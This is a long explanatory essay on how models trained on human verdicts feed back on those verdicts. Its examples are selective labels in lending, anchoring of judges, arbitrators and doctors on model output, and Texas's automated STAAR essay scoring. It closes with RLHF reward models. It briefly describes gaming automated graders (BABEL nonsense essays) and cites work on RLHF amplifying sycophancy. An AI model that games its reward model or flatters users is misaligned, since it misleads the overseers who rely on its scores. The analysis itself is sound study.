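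The lag formula assumes that people judge a random share of the cases. A school might instead send examiners only the essays that the model is unsure about. If these make up a quarter of the total, *q* is 25% overall, but it is 100% for these essays and zero for the rest, where the model keeps learning from its own marks.

The examiners' marks are then selective labels, like a lender's repayment records. Courts have the same problem, because a judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant would return for trial. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve.

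Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study what happens when a lender repeatedly retrains a model on the applicants it accepted. They first show how badly this can go wrong, with an example in which the applicants don't react to the model at all:

1. There are two kinds of applicant. Type A makes up 90% of the population and type B 10%. All of them would repay.
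2. The model has one parameter, *θ*, between 0 and some maximum. It can raise the predicted chance of repayment for type B only by lowering it equally for type A. At *θ* = 0, it gives everyone 50%.
3. If the lender could see every label, the best setting would be *θ* = 0, because favouring type B would mean underestimating nine times as many people.
4. Suppose the lender starts with any *θ* above 0 and accepts applicants whose predicted chance is at least 50%. It accepts only type B, and all of them repay.
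5. On these data, a higher *θ* always fits better, so retraining moves *θ* to its maximum.

If the maximum is 5, the retrained model gives type B a 99.3% chance of repaying and type A a 0.7% chance. Its average log loss on accepted applicants is 0.007, which is nearly perfect. Its average loss on the whole population is about 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the model that gives everyone 50%. The next retraining changes nothing, because the lender still sees only type B.

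This model is deliberately too simple to predict that everybody will repay. A more flexible model might avoid this failure, but the accepted applicants' records would still contain no information about whether type A applicants repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and assuming, within a known range, the repayment rate that gives the model the highest loss. Suppose the lender knows that between 10% and 30% of a certain kind of rejected applicant would repay, and the model predicts 20%. The model's expected loss is a straight-line function of the true rate, so it is highest at one end of the range. Here that end is 30%, where the loss is 0.64, compared with 0.50 if the true rate is 20%. The method uses the real labels for accepted applicants. For rejected applicants, it minimises a smooth formula that is always above this worst-case loss,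 by at most 0.69.

The limits come from similar applicants whom the lender has accepted. The method assumes a maximum rate, *L*, at which the chance of repayment can change as applicants become less alike. If 40% of the nearest accepted applicants repay, the rejected applicants are one unit away from them, and *L* is 0.15, then between 25% and 55% of the rejected applicants would repay.

For a standard logistic model, one retraining with the worst-case method differs from one retraining with all the labels by at most a constant times the average width of the limits, counting accepted applicants as zero. Let *κ* be the largest such difference. If *η* = *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, so that retraining with all the labels would converge, the worst-case method eventually stays within *κ*/(1 − *η*) of the true stable model. The errors from successive retrainings can add up to 2*κ* when *η* is 0.5 and 10*κ*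 when *η* is 0.9. The proof shows only that the method stays within this distance, not that it converges.

They tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 people applied for loans, and the model's predictions affected their later scores. The average gap between the limits soon fell to around 10 percentage points and then to 8. The worst-case method came closer to the true stable model than any other method that also lacked the rejected applicants' labels, including simple retraining on accepted applicants. Its average loss was close to that of a model trained with every label.

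The method depends on *L*, which the lender can't work out from its accepted applicants, because two populations could have the same repayment rates among accepted applicants but very different rates among rejected ones. In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the correct value. When they estimated it from 2,000 applicants accepted at random, the estimate was nearly twice the true value and the final model was further from the stable one, but the model's average loss rose by only 0.001. A rough estimate was therefore good enough in this simulation, though getting it required accepting some applicants at random.

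### From loans to escalations and appeals

Valdrighi and colleagues' labels are outcomes, but some of their results carry over to human verdicts, depending on how cases reach a person.

Their results carry over best when the model itself escalates cases, for example every essay it gives between 40 and 60 marks. As with the loans, the model's score alone then determines which cases get a label. Examiners see all the essays in that range, so their marks are a fair sample of how they would mark such essays. These marks are not direct evidence of how they would mark essays that the model confidently gave 90. Limits based on similar essays may help, but only if human verdicts change gradually from one case to the next. An essay copied from the internet may look to the model almost exactly like an honest one, yet an examiner who recognised it would give it zero.

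Good results on escalated essays also don't show that the model handles the others well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) reports that adding labels based on experts' consistent decisions may barely change a model's performance on cases that already had labels, but can greatly change how it handles cases that had none. A developer who compared the two versions only on the originally labeled cases could easily miss the difference.

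Escalation is more dangerous than lending in one way. A bank's record of a rejected applicant leaves the repayment result blank, but a school's record of an essay that nobody escalated still contains the model's mark. Unless the school notes where that mark came from, the developer will probably train on it.

Appeals are harder to learn from, because the people affected decide which cases get a human verdict, and they have information that the model lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same difficulty for judges, who may use unrecorded information when they decide which outcomes anyone gets to see. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring hidden factors that affect both the selection and the outcome leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.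 Valdrighi and colleagues' limits don't solve this, because they assume that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded features would get the same labels on average. Two essays may have the same recorded features, but perhaps only one of the students knows that the scanner missed a page, and that student appeals.

Suppose the model fails 1,000 essays, 100 of them wrongly. If 60 of the wrongly failed students appeal, along with 90 of the other 900, examiners will overturn 60 of the 150 appeals, or 40%, although only 10% of the fails were wrong. A model retrained as if the appeals were typical would become far too lenient. If instead most of the wrongly failed students don't know how to appeal, and only 10 of them appeal along with 190 of the others, examiners will overturn only 5% of appeals, and the model will look better than it is. In both cases, nobody appeals against an undeserved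 pass, so the school gets no human verdicts on those.

The bank can't find out later whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but the school still has every essay and can ask an examiner to mark any of them, including a random sample of those that nobody escalated or appealed. The new marks will show the full gap only if the model's marks don't influence the examiners.

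## Do human verdicts stay independent when the model speaks first?

Human verdicts can correct a model only if people reach them without the model's help. A fresh human label is a verdict that a person gives on a current case without seeing the model's verdict. In many institutions, staff see the model's verdict first, then accept or change it. The recorded verdict is attributed to a person, but it may be partly the model's. A developer who retrains on such verdicts is training the model partly on its own output.

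### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese judges long needed their superiors' approval to issue a judgment. The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* explains that the Supreme People's Court abolished this rule in the 2014–2017 reforms but worried that unsupervised judges would become inconsistent, so it promoted "similar judgments for similar cases". Some courts began developing software that compares a judgment with earlier ones and warns the judge's superiors if it differs significantly.

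The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu province that reads the case file, predicts the sentence and issues a warning if the judge's actual sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold. The warning could prompt a judge who is unusually harsh after a bad night's sleep to reconsider. But the judge would see the same warning if the sentence were right and the prediction wrong.

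*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo's 2026 summary of fieldwork and document analysis, reports that judges must justify a deviation to their court's leadership before proceeding. Court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a similar case. Some platforms propose corrections automatically, and others draft the whole judgment. Judges at one Jiangsu court called the result "multiple-choice justice". According to Luo, judges now start from a recommended outcome and look for precedents to support it.

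Fieldwork like this can show what happens after an alert and what judges fear if they ignore one. It can't measure how many sentences the alerts changed, because nobody knows what the judges would have decided without them. People often don't notice when a number has influenced them, and those who resent the software may exaggerate its effect. Luo's summary also doesn't give the number of judges interviewed. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, used official reports on two court supervision platforms. The reports show how the judiciary wants such systems to work, but he did not study how judges use them.

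Conformity is probably far from complete. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024) analysed the text of 523 Chinese judicial documents. More similar cases had more similar reasoning, but the sentences imposed were not significantly closer. Comparing wording may miss what makes two crimes alike, so this is weak evidence about any particular alert, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese judges everywhere now give the sentence a computer expects.

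### A recommended sentence on the prosecutor's screen

Shanghai's "206" system influences cases earlier, when prosecutors decide what sentence to recommend. In their 2026 summary, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin explain that developers trained the system on past verdicts and that it considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Their fieldwork suggests that prosecutors who see the system's recommendation first find it very hard to recommend a different sentence, even when the case may warrant one.

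In Wu and Lin's data from Shanghai's prosecution service, judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. The system may have helped prosecutors recommend better sentences. But according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, it also produces sentencing recommendations for judges. If a prosecutor and a judge both follow the same prediction, their agreement comes partly from the model rather than from independent judgment. The gap could also arise if prosecutors used the system mainly for routine cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway.

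The prediction can also change the case itself. Wu and Lin describe prosecutors showing defendants a predicted sentence, such as three to five years, and offering to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor is using it. If a defendant pleads guilty because of the prediction, the case is recorded as another guilty plea with a sentence in the predicted range.

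### How conforming rulings become the next similar cases

When a judge adjusts a sentence to avoid an alert, the adjusted sentence joins the records that the software searches. Under rules in force since July 2020, Chinese judges are to give priority to similar cases from the past three years.

Suppose the software's prediction for a certain kind of theft is the average sentence over the past three years, currently 36 months, and it sends an alert when a draft sentence is more than 20% above or below that. Judges now believe these thefts deserve 48 months, but they give 43 to avoid alerts. Within three years the new rulings will have replaced the old ones, and the average will be at least 43 months. The upper limit will then be about 52 months, so judges can give the 48 they wanted, later than they would have without the alerts.

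Now suppose judges want 48 months only when a carer steals from a patient, as happens in one theft in 20, and the software doesn't record the thief's occupation. The judges again give these carers about 43 months. Such cases are too rare to raise the average by half a month, so the upper limit never reaches 44. If a developer later adds occupation to the inputs, the new model will predict about 43 months for carers, although every judge thought they deserved 48.

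The court's statistics would look reassuring throughout, with few alerts and a close match between predicted and actual sentences. The court could recover some of the lost information by saving each draft before any alert appears. But a judge who expects an alert may write a first draft that avoids it.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that provides private arbitrators as an alternative to court, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and offers it for cases begun after 3 November 2025 if both parties opt in. An official quoted by Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, said the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment."

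The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a page about the service, sets out the procedure:

1. The parties submit their claims, evidence and legal authorities, and check the software's summaries of them.
2. The software analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
3. The software drafts an award.
4. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, signs it and issues it.

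The parties don't see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. They can correct a misreading of their own case, but they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed the draft's result or any of its wording.

The association emphasises that the award is the arbitrator's own, which settles who is responsible for it. But a developer who needs a fresh label would need to know what the arbitrator would have decided after reading only the parties' documents, and that can't be inferred from who is responsible for the award.

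LawSites' *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reports that arbitrators' edits feed back into the system "for continuous improvement". Like the examiners who saw the model's mark first, an arbitrator who is drawn towards the draft will change it too little, so the system will receive too small a correction. If the arbitrator changes nothing, the developer can't tell whether they agreed after careful thought or only skimmed the draft.

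Arbitrators who tested the tool told the association that they got through case materials 30–50% faster. They may have spent less time finding documents, which would be harmless, or less time thinking about who should win. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, an account on the association's website, the arbitrator Pipkin says that working with the developers turned his scepticism into trust. The trust may be deserved, but a reviewer who trusts the drafts has less reason to search them for mistakes.

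The American Arbitration Association's pages give figures for time and cost but none for how often arbitrators change the drafts. That rate could not be measured in early 2026. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The association's estimate that cases finish 20–25% faster dates from before the launch. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the figure in October 2025 and attributed it to early testing.

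Even when a revision rate becomes available, it will be hard to interpret. If 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and the arbitrator corrects them all, the rate is 10% and every award is right. If 20 are wrong and the arbitrator corrects only half, the rate is also 10%, but 10 wrong awards take effect.

The association's guidance requires arbitrators to use independent judgment, but a signed award doesn't show a court whether they did. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, and how anyone could detect such reliance without an obvious sign such as an invented citation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the U.S. case *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first to raise in court whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has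 outsourced the role.

The association could test this with mock cases by giving two groups of arbitrators the same documents, along with a draft favoring the claimant for one group and the respondent for the other. If both groups mostly signed the drafts they received, their signatures would be weak evidence about the merits. Researchers have already tried similar experiments on doctors.

### Judging before or after the advice

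Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 X-rays, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and about 46%, so experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Every X-ray came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

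Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had been trained in AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73% on average, while those who received advice without deliberate errors scored 85%.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the tool afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to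 ask for a colleague's opinion.

Answering first therefore protects people from bad advice but also makes them discount good advice. An institution that only wants the best final verdict might reasonably hesitate to require it, but it can keep both answers, using the first as a label for the model and the second as the verdict of record. Wu and Lin recommend that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. For that opinion to serve as a fresh label, the court would also have to save it where nobody can edit it later.

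A first answer may still be careless if the person knows that the model's answer is about to appear. In the veterinary experiment, recording a provisional answer didn't lengthen the time people spent on the task, but we can't infer from this how hard they thought before answering. An institution could check whether first answers are careless by comparing them with verdicts from people who expect no advice.

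### When the judges lose practice

Hiding the model's verdict on one case doesn't undo the effect of working with the model on hundreds of others. People who rely on the model may gradually become worse at judging without it, or come to share its standards.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether doctors used the software. The study compared examinations done without it in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations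 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But this was an observational comparison of two periods, with no control group of similar clinics that didn't use the software. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, although the researchers adjusted for some differences. The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, counting those with the software, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive without prompts on the screen. That could improve quickly if the clinics removed the software.

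Either explanation is a problem for a developer. Suppose a hospital uses its doctors' unassisted findings as labels for a new model. If the doctors now miss adenomas they would once have found, the hospital will count the new model's correct detections of them as false alarms. The doctors didn't see a model's output on those patients, but an earlier model has changed what they find.

Detecting an adenoma is a different skill from weighing two sides of a contract dispute, so the six-point fall can't be used to predict what will happen to arbitrators. But judges face a similar problem. In an article in The Diplomat, Chinese judges said that experienced colleagues didn't need the similar-case systems, while inexperienced ones were willing to use them to learn how to hear cases. A senior judge who ignores the software can draw on years of earlier practice, but a new judge who learned from it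 may give the same verdicts as the model even without using it.

An institution can check whether its staff are losing skill at judging cases by keeping a set of old cases with carefully agreed verdicts and asking staff to judge some of them without help, before deployment and at intervals afterwards. It should use different cases each time, because people remember cases they have judged, and include staff who don't use the model, so that it doesn't mistake a general change in standards for a loss of skill.

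### When people override the model

People can avoid anchoring on a model's output, and they sometimes resist it for good reasons. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners could check the score against other information about the families. An arbitrator could likewise check a model's verdict against the full case file, but only by reading the file closely enough to find reasons to disagree.

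Advice can also have little effect on a court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge received a risk assessment when setting the terms of arrested people's release before trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that providing the assessment had little overall impact on the judge's decisions. An average near zero can hide changes in opposite directions, and the assessment was a forecast of the defendant's behaviour, not a draft judgment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that court officials will be as suggestible as radiologists in an experiment.

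Overriding a model doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. Forbidding overrides would therefore lose what those judges know, but encouraging every judge to override might make decisions worse.

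These results concern whether verdicts were correct, which bail researchers can partly check because they later learn how released defendants behaved. A developer who wants to know what human judges think can learn even from a mistaken override, because it records a judgment that the model failed to predict. But overrides come mostly from cases where someone disagreed strongly enough to act, and anchoring may have made the change smaller. Leaving a draft unchanged also doesn't prove that the reviewer agreed with it. If a reviewer would have rejected 20 of 100 drafts when working alone but overrides only eight after reading them, the records show eight disagreements and 92 apparent agreements, and a developer can't tell from them which 12 drafts the reviewer accepted only because the model had answered first.

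## What happened when Texas let a model of essay graders give the grades?

Since December 2023, a model trained to predict human graders' scores has graded most of the written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which students take every year from third grade to high school. The results help decide who graduates and which schools the state rates as failing. The people who check the model don't see its scores, unlike an arbitrator who edits a model's draft, so Texas has a steady supply of new, independent human scores to compare with the model's. The public argument has mostly been about weaker evidence than this.

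Texas adopted the model after a new law limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points, which left the state with six to seven times as many written answers to grade. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the Texas Education Agency expected to save $15–20 million a year on human scorers. An official said the agency had hired about 6,000 scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. In May 2026 The Austin Chronicle reported, citing an agency representative, that the number of scorers fell by almost 10,000 in 2024, from about 15,000. The Tribune's 2024 figure was a forecast, and the Chronicle's count may cover more of the year's tests, but neither article defines "scorer". Both sets of figures imply a cut of roughly two-thirds.

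### How an answer gets its score

The agency calls the model an automated scoring engine. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the process:

1. Students answer new questions in a field test that doesn't count towards their results. Educators choose sample answers to illustrate each score, and human scorers train on these. By the agency's account, people then score about 3,000 answers, twice each.
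2. The developer trains the engine to predict the human scores. The agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and to give a similar spread of scores.
3. During the real test, the engine scores every answer in English. At least 25% then go to people, including answers that look odd or that the engine scores with low confidence.
4. If a person has scored an answer, that score is the verdict of record.

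The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, reports that about 10% of answers are chosen at random for people to score. That spring, the scoring engine gave the final score on 72% of 9.7 million answers, and people scored the rest.

A few days after testing ended, the developer retrained the engine on human scores from the random sample, then rescored every answer. The developer left the engine's own scores out of the training data, which avoids the lag that a 25% human share would otherwise cause. But the retraining used only the human scores that had arrived in time, which for one tenth-grade essay question covered 2,515 essays, or 6% of the random sample. Two human readers had also agreed on the scores for most of the answers supplied for retraining, so the engine learned less from essays on which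 readers disagreed.

The agreement requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. As in the earlier marking example, a model that copies examiners well has none of their noise, so it should agree with them better than they agree with each other. A model that only matches the human rate could have an error of its own as large as that noise. The examiners' noise tends to average out over a school's essays, but the model may repeat its error on every essay of the same kind.

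### What the random sample found

In spring 2024, the engine's score on short answers matched the final human score 87.1% of the time on average, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. The engine did worst relative to people on a tenth-grade question, where it matched 79.5% of the time and people matched 84.1%. That shortfall was within the technical report's limit of 5.25 percentage points, so the question passed overall, but it failed for boys and for students still learning English.

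These figures make the engine look slightly better than it was. An expert had settled some of the disagreements between scorers, so the final human scores were less noisy than one person's. The random sample also included the answers used for retraining, about 29% of the short answers. The figures are still good evidence that the engine predicted typical human scores about as well as another scorer would have.

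The sample is also relevant to a complaint about zeros. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article by the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that about 80% of written answers on the English II test got zero in the engine's first round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. The agency replied that most students who take the test in December are retaking it after a low score. That doesn't explain the sharp rise in zeros in the Lewisville district, where some students take the test for the first time in December.

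On all eight essay questions in the spring 2024 sample, the engine gave fewer zeros for an essay's ideas than people did. The largest gap was in fifth grade, where the engine gave 38% of essays a zero and people gave 47% a zero. This makes it unlikely that the engine generally gave too many zeros that spring, but it doesn't show what happened in December.

However, the random sample left out essays that the software had given zero under fixed rules, such as those with eight words or fewer and those that mostly copied the question or reading passage. These made up about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% in third grade, and no human scorer checked them. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), a letter about the previous round, had said such answers went to trained scorers. Most of the automatic zeros were probably right, but the agency would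 need people to score some of them to find out how many were wrong.

### Why the rescoring figures are not error rates

A parent or district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. The request costs $50, which the agency waives if the score goes up. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, give these results:

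| Requests | Number submitted | Share raised |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 answers | about 43% |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| All of Texas, 2025 (by late July) | about 21,600 tests | 28% (nearly 6,200) |
| All of Texas, spring 2026 | 64,489 requests | 21% (more than 13,300) |

The sources don't all count the same thing. Menchaca reports only 2,758 requests statewide in spring 2024, fewer than the number of answers from Dallas alone. This may be because one request can cover several answers or because the Dallas figure includes other subjects.

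Districts choose which tests to submit, and they have to pay for the ones whose grades don't change, so they pick those that look too low. The share raised, between a fifth and two-fifths in the table, is therefore not the engine's error rate across all tests. That share fell as the number of requests tripled, as we would expect if districts had first sent the tests most likely to be raised.

The agency also doesn't let a review lower a score, so the figures count only disagreements that raised one. Two human readers would also produce many of these. In the spring 2024 sample, two readers gave eighth-grade essays the same score for ideas 61.5% of the time. The second reader would be higher in about half of the other 38.5%, so if the state had replaced one reader's score with another's on randomly chosen essays and ignored any decreases, about 19% would have gained points for ideas.

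People had given the original score on 42% of the tests whose scores were raised in 2026. That is more than their usual share of the scoring, but it doesn't show that they are less accurate than the engine, because people are given the answers the engine scores with low confidence, and these are harder for people to score too. On the low-confidence short answers in 2024, two human scorers agreed 78.9% of the time, six points less than on the random sample.

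The agency's defence has a similar weakness. It points out that the raised scores are a small share of the total, and 6,200 out of more than 3 million reading tests is only about 0.2%. But nobody had asked for a review of 99.3% of the tests. From the rescoring data alone, the share of tests that would rise on review could be anywhere from 0.2% to 99.5%.

The third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% of them gained points, nearly 40% by four or more on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted gained points. But in the 2024 random sample, the engine and people differed by more than one point on only about 7% of third-grade essays for ideas, and on about as many for spelling and grammar. The engine may have handled the 2025 question badly, or teachers may have been good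 at spotting the few essays with serious mistakes. A random sample of third-grade essays from 2025 would help to tell which.

To compare the engine's mistakes with people's, the agency would need the engine and ordinary scorers to grade the same random sample of answers, then count how often the engine scored higher and how often it scored lower. Its existing 10% sample does most of this, but it measures disagreement with human scorers. To measure error, the agency would also need a panel of experienced educators to agree on the score each answer deserves, without seeing the other scores. It could then check whether the engine or the ordinary scorers came closer to the panel.

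More rescoring will not provide this comparison if it covers only certain students. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* announced that, from December 2025, people would automatically rescore the essays of students who had just missed a higher level. This is a sensible protection for those students, but students who reached the level because of a generous score are not rescored. If the reviews also can't lower scores, they will raise the pass rate even when the original scores were right on average.

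### The districts' lawsuit

In August 2024 five school districts sued the state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, to stop him from publishing that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. They argued, among other objections, that automated scoring had made the test results unreliable. Their witnesses described results they couldn't explain, such as an eight-point drop in fifth-grade science scores, and said that many of the tests they sent for rescoring had come back with higher scores. A trial judge blocked the ratings.

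The state called experts on testing, including Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests. Ho testified that the engine did better than a second human scorer would have. He thought the evidence pointed to "a real decline in achievement". The agency's director of assessment noted that the fifth-graders of 2024 had been in first grade when schools closed in 2020.

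In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's decision on 3 July 2025 and dismissed the case. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that the commissioner was immune from the suit unless he had acted unlawfully, and that state law didn't specify whether people or machines should grade the tests. Brister also held that the districts needed expert evidence to challenge the scoring and had offered none. He wrote that the rescored tests could show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

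Brister was correct about that, but the same is true of the state's evidence. It shows that the engine predicts human scores well, but those scores could be wrong, for example if the scorers and the engine both gave too much credit for length. The evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether automation changed students' grades, because that depends on what human scorers would have given, right or wrong.

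The ruling also left useful data unexamined. The districts had asked for records of rescoring requests from 2021 to 2024, mostly from before the engine. These could have shown how often a review raised scores that people had given, although the 2023 redesign of the test would have complicated the comparison. A dissenting judge would have allowed a limited search for evidence, but the majority thought the request would mean gathering millions of scores and was too broad at that stage of the case.

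### What changed the school ratings

In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that rescoring had given about 27,200 students extra credit and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency said the engine had scored none of the answers involved. They were "text entry" answers, in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase. In an annual review, experts had decided to accept some answers that the original rules rejected. A spokesperson gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" where the correct answer was "first".

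Reviews of individual tests have also changed ratings. The Austin Chronicle reports that Arlington's school district sent tests back to the agency and that 38 of its schools received higher scores in December 2025, with some ratings rising by a whole letter, such as from F to D. Because a review can't lower a score, a district can gain by submitting more tests, even if its original scores were as accurate as its neighbours'. The principal of a Dallas high school where most families have low incomes doubted that parents there would risk $50 on a review, and was glad that the district did it for them.

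### Writing for an automated grader

Students can also respond to an automated grader by changing how they write. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known demonstration that this could work. In 2014 he and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial essay graders gave high marks to some of these essays, which had features that usually go with good writing.

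Texas's engine also uses such features, including sentence variety, paragraphing and the complexity of the text, along with others related to meaning. One of the defences its developers added is to send an answer to a person if too many of its words never appeared in the training data. In spring 2024, people gave nearly all of these answers zero. This offers some protection against gibberish, but it doesn't show how the engine would score a fluent essay that uses ordinary words and makes no sense. The agency could test that by slipping some of these essays into the scoring.

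Schools are already preparing students for automated scoring. In 2024 the Brownsville district was adding tools with automated scoring to its test preparation so that students would be comfortable with it. Sarah Walker, an English teacher in Austin, told the Austin Chronicle that she thought she had once used AI to score her class's practice essays, because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". Companies now sell imitations of the state's scoring. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026) announces a product whose scores were within one point of the official score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers. That figure means little unless we know how many points each answer was worth. On a two-point question, a program that gave every answer one point would always be within one point of the official score.

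An imitation can affect how students write even if it isn't very accurate. A student can submit a draft, change a sentence, see whether the score rises and repeat this as often as they like, which no human scorer would allow. They will learn some things that improve their essays, such as fixing spelling or adding evidence, but they may also learn habits that only raise the score. Students also learned formulas to please human examiners, so the fact that these tools exist isn't evidence that writing in Texas has got worse.

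The agency could look for such an effect in its random sample. If students are learning tricks that work on the engine but not on people, the engine's scores should rise from year to year compared with human scores on the same essays. The agency would have to keep an old version of the engine and run it on each year's answers, because yearly retraining on human scores would hide part of the change. Even then, the comparison would miss any trick that also works on human scorers.

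## How do these problems reach the reward models that train AI systems?

A Texas student can practice against an imitation of the state's scoring engine. Training an AI system against a reward model automates this kind of practice and repeats it many thousands of times. The reward model's scores keep changing the system whose answers it scores, whereas essay graders and court software mostly assess cases they didn't influence.

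### From paired comparisons to a trained policy

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps, which developers usually repeat:

1. Developers sample answers from a language model and collect human evaluations of them. Often they show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better.
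2. They train a reward model to predict those choices.
3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (the policy) so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

To turn choices between pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

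P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer *a*, the best-fitting lead is about 0.4. The formula can't represent some patterns of preference, such as when most raters prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

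In the third step the policy is trained to raise *r*, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

average *r* − (1/*β*) × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures drift. It is the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. A large *β* means a weak penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

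A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-*N*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples *N* answers to a request, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This method is useful for studying the problem because the mathematics is easy.

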